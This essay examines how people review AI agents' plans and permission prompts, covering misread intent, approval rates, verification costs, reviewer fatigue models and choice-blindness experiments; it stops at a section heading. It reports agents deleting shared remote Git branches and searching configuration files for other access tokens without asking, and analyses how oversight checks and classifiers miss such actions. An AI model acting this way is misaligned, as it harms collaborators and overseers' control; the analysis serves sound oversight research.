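# Fluency and rubber-stamping in human review of AI-written plans

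## What the reviewer is asked to approve and how a miss is counted

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers commonly have the agent stop at certain points and show a person what it is about to do. The person then approves, corrects or refuses the action. This safeguard works only if the person would notice that something was wrong, and most of the relevant studies measured something slightly different from whether people notice.

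The failure at issue is misread intent, where an agent takes a request to mean something other than what its principal wanted. The principal is the person whose request the agent carries out, and usually also reviews what the agent proposes. Principals know better than anyone else what they meant, which should help them catch a misreading. But agents ask for approval often, and they write smooth, orderly prose whether or not they have understood the request. A reviewer can then start rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal.

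### Restatements, plans and permission prompts

The first thing an agent can submit for approval is a restatement, in its own words, of what it thinks the principal wants. This practice comes from the military, where a subordinate restates an order before acting on it and officers call the restatement a back-brief or confirmation brief. The closest equivalent in a current AI product is probably the requirements file in Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon. According to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the user types a prompt, the tool turns it into a requirements document, and the user reviews and confirms that document before any design work starts.

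A plan is the list of steps an agent proposes to take. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can switch on a plan mode in which the agent reads files and explores but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves its plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the user's options: approve the plan and let an automated check supervise the rest, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor. Plans are also used outside coding. Before ChatGPT's deep research feature starts on a long report, it may ask the user clarifying questions, and it then shows a research plan that the user can change, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

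xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for tasks with unclear requirements and notes that the agent can enter the mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous. That helps with ambiguity the agent has registered. An agent that has already settled on the wrong reading has nothing to trigger the pause.

A permission prompt is a narrower request, to approve one action during the work, such as running a command. Claude Code's Manual mode shows one before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex by default works freely inside its own folder but asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. It always asks before calling an outside tool that the tool's maker has labelled destructive.

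Both companies now let a second model answer these prompts in the user's place. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several paid plans would start in auto mode from August 2026. For those users, the plan may be the last important thing a person reads. The first option on Claude Code's approval screen both accepts the plan and leaves later actions to the automated check.

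### The deleted branches

Git is the system most programmers use to keep track of versions of their code. A branch in Git is a separate line of work. It can exist as a local branch on one person's computer and as a remote branch on the server the whole team shares. Deleting a local branch affects only that computer, but deleting a remote branch removes it from the shared server, where a colleague may have been relying on it.

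Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions one entry in which an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. In an example the post adapts from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a search pattern to select some of them and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only local branches.

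Suppose the user did mean local branches and the agent had first shown its understanding and its plan. The following text is an invented example.

> You would like old, unused branches removed from the repository so that the branch list is short and easy to read. Current work and the main branch will stay as they are.
>
> 1. List the branches with the date of the last change to each.
> 2. Select those already merged into the main branch and unchanged for 90 days.
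> 3. Delete the selected branches.
> 4. Report the names of the deleted branches so that you have a record.

This plan is pretty good, but it fits both readings of the request equally well because it doesn't say whether the branches are local or remote. It gives details where that is easy (90 days, a record at the end) and reassures the reader about the main branch. A principal who has local branches in mind will read "branches" that way and find nothing to object to. If step 3 had said "delete the remote branches on that list", the principal would at least have had a chance to notice the misunderstanding.

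A stricter format would not have supplied the missing word. Kiro writes its requirements in a fixed pattern (WHEN some condition holds, THE SYSTEM SHALL do something), which Kiro describes as unambiguous. But "WHEN a merged branch shows no change for 90 days THE SYSTEM SHALL delete it" follows the pattern and still doesn't specify which branches it covers, because the pattern fixes only the grammar of a requirement.

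The permission prompt does show the difference, but only in the syntax of the command. To delete a local branch named old-login, the agent would run `git branch -d old-login`. To delete the remote one, it would run `git push origin --delete old-login`, where "origin" is the usual name for the shared server. Someone fluent in Git can see at a glance that the second command affects more than their own computer, but someone less fluent sees a branch name they recognise and the word "delete", which is what they asked for. If the agent selects branches by pattern, as it did in Anthropic's example, the prompt may show only the pattern and no branch names.

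So a principal could read the restatement and the plan attentively, approve both, and still lose the remote branches, which would be a miss but not rubber-stamping.

### Misreading, bad planning and harmful actions

An agent can understand a request and still go wrong. If it knows that the principal means local branches but selects them by date alone and deletes one that holds unfinished work, it has made a planning error. Or the deletion might fail because the agent lacks access, and the agent might then search configuration files, without asking, for other access tokens, which may have been issued for a different task. An agent did this in another of the cases Anthropic adapted from its log. Such a search is a harmful action however well the agent understood the request.

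OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, draws part of this distinction. It files misunderstanding the task under misaligned goals, with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It keeps this apart from execution errors, where the assistant understands the task and makes a mistake in carrying it out. (The third risk on its list, harmful instructions, concerns harm that comes from obeying the user, which is a different matter from an agent proposing something harmful unprompted.)

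Anthropic's post instead sorts dangerous actions by four causes: overeagerness, honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page, and a model with goals of its own. Misreading the request is not on the list. The post classifies the deleted branches as overeagerness, which it defines as understanding the user's goal and then taking more initiative than the user would approve. That definition fits poorly with the post's own phrase about a misinterpreted instruction. The agent may have believed that the user wanted the remote branches gone, or it may have understood the request and deleted them as an extra step. Only the first is a misread intent, and a reviewer looking at the proposed command could not tell which it was.

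The faults also overlap. Deleting the remote branches was harmful and perhaps a misreading too. If the principal had instead wanted the shared server cleared and the agent had deleted merged local copies, the misreading would have been of the same kind but done almost no damage. A reviewer looking for danger would have approved it.

Results about one kind of fault do not automatically carry over to another, because catching each kind takes different knowledge. A reviewer recognises a dangerous command from general knowledge of what such commands do, so a colleague who never saw the request could recognise it too. Spotting a planning error takes knowledge of the particular project. To spot a misread intent, reviewers compare the agent's text with their own purpose, which takes no technical skill but works only if the text mentions the point on which the two differ. A novice might therefore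 be good at catching misread intent but hopeless at judging commands, while an outside expert might judge commands well but miss a misread intent.

A figure for dangerous commands could be too high or too low for misreadings. Reviewers might catch misreadings more often than dangerous commands because they know what they wanted, or less often because a reader who knows what was meant fills gaps in the text with that meaning.

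There is some evidence that recognising danger and knowing what someone agreed to are separate abilities, though it comes from a machine and people may fail differently. The automated check in Claude Code is a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, it found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced overwrite of the shared history, which the user had never mentioned.

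### Three rates

The approval rate, the share of all requests that reviewers approve, is the easiest figure for companies to collect, but it is of little use by itself. Two other rates measure how well someone reviews. The detection rate is the share of faulty plans or actions that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects. Engineers often report the false-negative rate, the share of faulty actions missed, instead of the detection rate. A system that misses 17% of faulty actions has a detection rate of 83%.

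Suppose a reviewer sees 100 plans, of which 5 rest on a misread intent and 95 are sound, and approves 97 of them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and this example applies that rate to plans only to make the arithmetic concrete. The three refusals could include anywhere from none to three of the plans that rest on a misread intent. The table adds a perfect reviewer for comparison.

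| Reviewer | Misread plans refused | Sound plans refused | Approval rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches three | 3 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 97% | 60% | 0% |
| Catches none | 0 of 5 | 3 of 95 | 97% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Catches all | 5 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one is useful and the other is worse than useless because that reviewer's refusals only delay good work. The perfect reviewer's approval rate differs from theirs by two percentage points.

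In general, if *b* is the share of plans that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − *b* × *d* − (1 − *b*) × *f*.

That is one equation with three unknowns. If 5% of plans are misread, a 97% approval rate means *d* is at most 60%, because the three refusals in every hundred plans can include at most three of the five misread ones. But this limit depends on *b*, which nobody knows in ordinary use. If only one plan in the hundred were misread, the same approval rate would fit a reviewer who caught it and refused two sound plans. A high approval rate could therefore mean rubber-stamping or an agent that is nearly always right.

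Comparing the detection rate *d* with the false alarm rate *f* is more informative. Someone who refuses 3% of plans at random will, on average, refuse 3% of the misread ones and 3% of the sound ones, so *d* must exceed *f* before there is any sign that the reviewer can tell them apart. Calibrated trust, meaning trust in an output when it is right and distrust when it is wrong, would produce a high *d* and a low *f*.

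Computing either rate requires knowing which plans were faulty. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows because they planted the faults. Identifying faults in the field is slow. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions but only 52 real overeager ones, because each of the 52 required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label it. Misread intent is even harder to label, because only the principal can say what they wanted, and they may not discover the mistake until the branches have been deleted.

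Suppose the principal sends the branch plan back because 90 days seems too short. By the definition above, this counts as a detection because the reviewer refused a misread plan. But the principal hasn't noticed the misreading, so the agent changes 90 to 180 and still deletes the remote branches. A study that records refusals without asking the reasons for them will overstate how often people catch misreadings.

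### Fluency, automation bias and approval fatigue

Researchers offer several easily confused explanations for why a reviewer lets a fault through. Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read or understand, and people may take that ease as a sign that it is true. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention over many approval requests.

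Fluency, automation bias and fatigue have different triggers. Fluency comes from the wording, so it can mislead a reviewer on the first plan of the day, whether a machine or a colleague wrote it. Automation bias depends on the source, and a cryptic line of code can produce it as readily as a polished paragraph if the reviewer believes the machine is more likely to be right. Fatigue depends on how many requests came before, and terse prompts don't prevent it. An experimenter can therefore separate the three by varying a plan's style, its stated author or its place in the queue while keeping everything else the same.

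None of the three is needed to explain the branch plan. OpenAI expects its agents to fill in the details of underspecified instructions while controlling side effects. If an agent fills in a detail without mentioning it, even a rested and sceptical reader has no statement of that detail to dispute.

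## Arguments about whether a plan is easier to check than to write

Approval steps rest on the idea that checking work takes less skill and time than doing it. If that is true, a principal who could not have written the branch plan can still approve it sensibly. Computer scientists, economists and engineers have argued over versions of this idea, and whether it holds depends a lot on what the reviewer compares the plan with.

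### Three comparisons behind one click

To approve the branch plan properly, a principal has to compare the restatement with what they meant, which takes no knowledge of Git. A colleague might guess what they meant from context, but if the principal says they meant local branches, no expert can correct them. However, someone who typed "clean up old branches" may never have thought about remote ones, in which case they have no intention about them until somebody asks.

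The principal also has to compare the plan with the restatement and judge whether these four steps would remove old, unused branches and leave current work alone. This takes knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that the work in a merged branch survives in the main branch. A colleague who had seen only the restatement could judge this as well as the principal, or better. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about handing research to AI agents, describes a reviewer forming a mental model of the intended computation, tracing each step against it and deciding whether a departure is a harmless variant or a real error. The paper argues that to judge whether a statistical analysis suits the data, a reviewer needs to know the same statistics as the person who chose it.

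The last thing to check is the plan's likely effects, such as whether a colleague still builds from one of those branches or whether the server keeps a backup. The principal may not know, but whoever runs the server probably does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that long-range planning has no ground truth against which to check that a plan is the best one, and that early errors compound over later steps. It contrasts this with software, where programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. Deleting branches is software work, but tests would not detect the loss of a colleague's branch.

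One click on "approve" covers all of this, and the record of the click doesn't show which comparisons the reviewer made.

### Where checking is easier

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a clear example of an answer that is easier to check than to find. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a correct answer in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds Sudoku puzzles and a website like Instagram. Engineers take years to write such a site, but a visitor can quickly see that it works.

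Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has an exact version of the idea that checking can be easier than finding. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a filled-in grid is a certificate that a Sudoku has a solution. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case checking is easier than finding for some problems. Similarly, a reader can confirm each line of a mathematical proof from earlier ones without being able to discover the proof.

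This conjecture has less bearing on plans than it seems to, because it covers only problems in NP, whose "yes" answers are by definition easy to check.

Someone who can't cook can still tell that a soup is too salty, because they can taste it and they are the authority on their own taste. A person approving a plan is like someone who has only the recipe, and they would need to know some cooking to see that the soup will be too salty. Wei's website is like the soup, because it already exists and people can try it.

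### Why a plan carries no certificate

The reviewer wants to know that nothing in the plan departs from what they meant. A fault has a short proof, such as "step 3 deletes branches from the shared server", but there is no short proof that a plan has no faults, so the reviewer has to rule out every way in which it could be wrong. Complexity theorists make a similar distinction between NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, and co-NP, the class whose "no" answers do, and most of them expect the two classes to differ. The parallel is loose, since nobody has a formal definition of what the reviewer meant, but it does show why confirming a fault is so much easier than confirming that there are none.

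Omissions are harder to catch. To notice that the branch plan doesn't say whether it means local or remote branches, the reader has to think of remote branches unprompted, which is some of the work of writing a different plan.

Checking can even be harder than writing. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A decent reply is that a customer can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. Reviewers can likewise send back any plan they can't follow. That helps with plans that leave the reviewer in doubt, but not with the branch plan, which is clear and leaves the reader confident.

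In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the broadest case that checking is hard. He disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who in Wentworth's account thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth expects that if he researched almost anything in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when buying, so the makers had no reason to fix them. He expects the same of work that people delegate to AI, because the person delegating doesn't know what to pay attention to.

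He also imagines outsourcing part of an app and getting back a large chunk of code. Software can prove that code meets a formal specification, but writing the specification would take him at least as much work as writing the code. It also assumes he understands what he wants well enough to formalise it. He doubts that he does even when choosing a refrigerator, since he couldn't recognise a correct proof that one model best served his long-term values. Here he challenges the idea that the principal is the authority on what they mean, though "which fridge is best for my life?" is a much harder question than "did you mean the branches on your own computer?"

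Commenters under the post objected that although anyone can improve almost any product with enough study, a buyer with ten minutes to spare still gains by buying, so delegation only has to beat doing the job yourself. I think that's right for keyboards and for most plans, but it is less comforting for an action that nobody can undo. Wentworth's evidence is also thin. He offers his own impression of his household goods and concedes that a proper test would be costly.

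*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts the point about specification into a formula. For novel work that no machine can check, the human effort *H* grows roughly as

*H* ~ (*ν* + *c*) × *E*,

where *E* is the size of the task, *ν* is the share of it that is new and that a person therefore has to specify, and *c* is the cost of checking. Perfect automatic checking would remove *c* but leave *ν* × *E*. Somebody still has to decide between local and remote, whether while typing the request or while reading the plan. If the principal decides at neither point, the agent decides for them.

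### Plans as credence goods

Economists have studied buyers in a similar position. A shopper can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third kind of good, called a credence good. The usual example is a car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods as those where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

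After a repair, a car owner finds out whether the car runs. If it doesn't, the mechanic did too little, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment. If it runs, the owner can't tell whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment, so overtreatment goes unnoticed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

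Deleting the remote branches looks a lot like overtreatment. The principal wanted a short branch list and got one. Nothing they can see afterwards shows whether the agent deleted only the local branches or also the ones on the server, at least until a colleague complains.

Car owners have long been advised to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk. The branch plan offers similar evidence, because it ends with a report of the deleted branches' names. The report proves that the agent did something, just as the old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but neither by itself proves that the work was needed. The car's owner can judge that from the part only if they know what a worn one looks like.

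The comparison with sellers fails on motive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer analyse sellers who profit from cheating, and the remedies they describe, such as warranties and keeping doctors separate from pharmacies, work by changing what the seller gains. An agent that has sincerely misread a request isn't trying to overcharge. The comparison still holds for the gap in knowledge, but that gap affects the plan's steps and their effects more than its restatement of the request, because the person who made the request knows more about what they meant.

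### Getting help with the check

Researchers on scalable oversight, who study how people can supervise AI on work they couldn't easily judge alone, respond that the reviewer should get help. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a model that writes an entire code base full of subtle bugs, which people are bad at finding. A second model can supply the missing short certificate by pointing to a suspected bug, and a person can then judge much more easily whether it is one.

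A critic model should work well for catching misread intent, because it can flag that "branches" has two meanings without information about which one the principal meant. The principal can then choose between them in five seconds, without knowing any complexity theory. But if the critic reports nothing, that proves very little, since it may have missed the same thing as the agent. If it flags every ambiguity (why 90 days? merged by whom?), it uses up the attention it was supposed to save.

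Another form of help is to break the work into pieces. Wentworth describes a scheme of Christiano's in which a person does a little work and passes subquestions to several AIs, which do the same in turn, until each piece is small enough to answer immediately. Wentworth objects that this repeats the difficulties of delegation at every level. A more specific worry for plans is that a flaw may not show in any single step. Each of the four steps in the branch plan is fine when read separately, so a reviewer who checks them one by one would pass them all and miss the problem unless somebody had added the question "which branches?" to the list of pieces.

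### How supervising may erode the supervisor's skill

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself reduces the reviewer's knowledge, which has been treated as fixed so far. She was a psychologist writing about process plants and aircraft, where machines had taken over routine control and people watched for trouble and stepped in when needed.

Bainbridge argues that operators lose their skill without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for some years may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something unusual is happening. Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, since people retrieve best what they use often, and they build such knowledge only by acting and seeing the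 results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

She also argued that if designers install a computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept, however much they practice. She called this "an impossible task". She suggested, among other things, that the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention.

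The comparison with plant operators only partly holds. A plant keeps running while its operator thinks, but someone reviewing a plan can think before anything runs. The argument about losing skill applies better, at least to judging steps and their effects. A programmer who has let an agent handle Git for two years will be slower to see what `git push origin --delete` does. It is less obvious that supervising makes people worse at knowing what they want. It might do so indirectly, if someone who no longer handles branches stops thinking of them as local or remote and so makes vaguer requests.

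Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who delegate have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider other interpretations, and that people who are new to a task may never acquire the skill. They add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they evaluate and train agents, but a tired reviewer approves whatever sounds fluent. Even if no developer intends it, training on those approvals favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful.

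The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan with many steps, which is harder to keep track of. That seems fair, but it only shows that adapting will be harder. This is a position paper with no new experiment. Its cited evidence for the erosion includes brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model and users' own accounts of their flagging attention. Neither measures whether someone catches fewer faulty plans after a year of approving plans. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect with agents is unknown.

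### When reading a plan is worth the time

A skilled reviewer may still decide not to read. As before, *b* is the share of plans that are faulty and *d* the detection rate, here of someone who reads. Let *L* be the loss from a faulty plan that goes ahead and *c* the cost of reading, both in minutes. Reading pays when

*b* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 2% of plans are faulty, a reader catches half of those, a missed fault takes 60 minutes to repair, and reading a plan takes 3 minutes. Reading then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes of repair per plan, less than the 3 minutes it takes, so it makes sense to approve without reading. If a missed fault takes 3,000 minutes (50 hours) to repair, reading saves an average of 30 minutes per plan. Reading breaks even when the repair takes 300 minutes.

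Real work mixes the two. Suppose that 1,000 plans come in and that 10 of them carry the larger loss.

| What the reviewer reads | Reading time (minutes) | Expected loss (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,788 | 1,788 |
| Everything | 3,000 | 894 | 3,894 |
| Only the 10 costly plans | 30 | 1,488 | 1,518 |

A reviewer who has to choose one habit for all plans should read none of them, because the faults missed that way waste less than half as much time as reading every plan would take. Experience will seem to confirm the choice, because only one plan in 5,000 has a fault that wastes a week. At 20 plans a day, the reviewer lets through about one such fault in a working year, along with about 99 that waste an hour each. The plan with the serious fault was still well worth three minutes of reading.

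The best policy is to read the ten high-stakes plans, but the reviewer has to know which ones those are, and that is harder when the AI has misread the request. Reviewers estimate the stakes from the request they think they made. Someone who meant local branches expects, at worst, to spend an hour restoring their own copy. If the plan concerns the shared server instead, they will find out that the stakes are higher only if the plan mentions the server and they read it.

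Skimming is a natural compromise. A ten-second look is worthwhile even at the 60-minute loss if it catches about 14% of faults. But it will tend to catch obvious faults, such as an alarming word, and overlook a missing word.

The inequality leaves out time lost to false alarms, and it treats a loss of 3,000 minutes as exactly fifty times as bad as a loss of 60, even if a colleague bears the loss. It also values each plan separately, so it doesn't include the skill that a reviewer maintains by reading plans, which was Bainbridge's concern.

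The pressure to skip review will probably grow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people verify it, and that firms will respond by deploying unverified work instead of slowing down. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a more disciplined way to skip review. Experts judge the AI's output on pilot tasks, and the organisation uses their judgments to calibrate a rule for which later answers it can release unread. Such a pilot would cover misread intent only if the principals themselves judged the output.

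### A model in which more review is less safe

The inequality also treats the detection rate as constant. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. In his model an automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets actions below a threshold run and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person. The person catches a dangerous action with probability

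*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and from the 65th onwards catches only one dangerous action in five.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalated it or because the reviewer was worn out. Lowering the guard's threshold for escalation reduces the first risk but raises the second. Suppose ten dangerous actions are waiting in the queue at a stage where the reviewer's attention is falling. Putting one more request ahead of them cuts the chance of catching each by two percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer of them on average. Escalating the extra request is worthwhile only if there is more than a 20% chance that it is dangerous and the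 reviewer catches it.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that he had labelled by hand. The table shows the results for three capacities.

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than the best setting each time. Turan says this result follows from the fatigue he assumed and that he tested no people. The reviewer in the model starts out perfect, unlike any real reviewer, and never recovers from fatigue. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous by his labels because he deliberately chose hard cases, and ordinary work has a much higher proportion of harmless requests. When he had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets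 of labels agreed only moderately about what was risky.

Turan's simulation supports the claim that past some point extra requests do harm, if attention declines roughly as he assumes. His paper opens with a stronger suggestion, that a guard that asks five times a day may be safer than one that asks five hundred times. The simulation doesn't support a reduction nearly that large, since its safest settings still escalate around two thirds of the actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one experiment that points the same way. Escalating selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false alarm rate of 1%. That experiment concerned covert misbehaviour by agents, and the figure comes from a single comparison.

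Both results are about dangerous actions, but a plan that misreads the request may not look dangerous. As a next step, Turan suggests basing escalation on the expected benefit of review, given the reviewer's remaining attention, instead of on risk alone. For misread intent, the guard would then have to estimate how likely the agent is to have misunderstood, and in the branch case it would have to do so from a four-word request.

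## Experiments on noticing that one's own meaning has been changed

In experiments since 2005, psychologists have given people a false record of what they had just chosen or said, and many didn't object. This task is close to checking a restatement, which a principal should be good at because it requires only knowing what they want. But most of these experiments used choices that participants had little reason to care about, and some participants noticed the change and kept quiet.

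### Swapped photographs and reversed opinions

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

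The participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time to look at two dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. The researchers then interviewed everyone with increasingly pointed questions. The total for the whole experiment was only 26%, even including swaps that participants claimed afterwards to have noticed.

Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has altered a choice or statement presented as one's own. Participants also gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, and independent raters found these as confident and detailed as reasons for real choices. Some of the reasons fitted only the face in their hand, as when a person who has picked a blonde woman says they liked her dark hair. Other reasons described the original face, such as a smile that the solemn woman in the photograph they were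 holding didn't have, so these participants still remembered something of their real choice.

When the researchers described the trick to participants who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would have noticed it. A principal's confidence that they would catch a wrong restatement is therefore poor evidence that they would.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions, which are more like requests than a preference between two strangers' faces is, because people put them into words and may care about them. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles and half rated statements about current disputes, such as whether governments ought to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants folded the first page over the back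 of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip carrying the original statements stuck there and exposed reversed versions underneath. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance ought to be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it ought to be permitted.

Participants then read some statements aloud, including two reversed ones, and explained their ratings. Before they explained, the experimenter summed up the apparent opinion as a question ("so you do agree that...?"). This is close to asking them to confirm a restatement, but participants corrected only 41% of the reversals on the spot, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two. More than half (53%) argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three raters who didn't know that view all agreed on which side they were taking.

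Participants who noticed the change mostly blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Almost nobody suspected the questionnaire. A principal who sees a wrong restatement might likewise assume that they typed the request badly, which does no harm as long as they still correct the restatement.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the test in Argentina with political statements shortly before a presidential election. In the face-to-face version, 56 people caught 40% of 131 altered answers. In a larger online version, nearly 2,500 people each saw four of their answers again, two of them altered, and were asked whether they would like to change each one. They kept 55% of the 4,848 altered answers.

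In the online version, participants also asked to change about 7% of the answers that nobody had altered. In the terms used for reviewing plans, they had a detection rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of about 7%, so they could tell altered answers from genuine ones but missed more than half of the alterations. However strongly someone had agreed with a statement, the program showed them as disagreeing only slightly, which is easier to overlook than the full reversal used in Sweden.

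### Swapped AI texts

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to AI-written text. Developers often train language models on the judgments of people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Wu had 50 online workers do this for 20 pairs each. After a choice, workers saw the chosen answer on a new page and sometimes had to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that identified it as the worker's choice. Workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers reported none.

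One worker had preferred an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The worker praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

The 91% miss rate is not a good estimate of how often principals would miss wrong restatements. These workers were judging replies to other people's questions, and nothing they cared about depended on the result. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so they may have had hardly any preference between the answers in many pairs. The page also didn't let them compare the two answers again. Wu gives a range of 86% to 94% for the share missed, but the real uncertainty is probably wider because the 200 swaps came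 from only 50 people and aren't independent tests.

Language models sorted the workers' written justifications by content, with some checking by hand. In 21% of the swaps, the justification drew on the substituted answer. In 34.5%, it described the answer the worker had originally chosen, although a different text was on the screen. Wu interprets this as a sign that workers remembered their original answer without consciously detecting the swap. Alternatively, these workers may have barely looked at the page and written down what they remembered. A principal who approved a restatement in that way would be approving their memory of the request, regardless of what the agent had written.

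### Noticing without objecting

People who don't report a swap may still have noticed it. In a questionnaire at the end of Wu's experiment, nine people who had reported no swaps described the manipulation. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, set out to measure how often this happens. They asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants had five seconds to look at each result before explaining their choice. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, on a sheet that showed every pair, they correctly identified 84% of the swaps and wrongly picked only about 3% of the unswapped pairs.

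It is hard to explain all of the evidence as hindsight. People who have just learned about the swaps could work out which ones they were simply by remembering which photograph appeared and seeing that they like the other one better. But 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changed selections before the researchers revealed anything. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps that they let pass without comment.

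Ten participants never objected during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Others assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error. A principal working with an AI agent has no experimenter to humour and wants the job done properly, so they would probably speak up more often. If they don't, the agent proceeds as if they had noticed nothing. But the remedy differs, because clearer wording would do little for someone who notices and stays silent. They need an easier way to object.

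Grassi and colleagues showed more swaps than the original study and used no sleight of hand, so their results don't mean that everyone in the earlier experiments secretly noticed. Some people may also have felt that something was slightly off, but not enough to act on it. Among the 816 Argentinians who left both altered answers alone, Rieznik and colleagues found that 60% had rated their confidence lower in both altered answers than in both genuine ones. If the alterations had not affected confidence, this would have happened about one time in six. Some of the gap arises because people are less sure of mild opinions. When the researchers compared only answers of similar mildness, average confidence was 74 out of 100 for the unnoticed alterations and 80 for the genuine answers.

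### The cancellation letter

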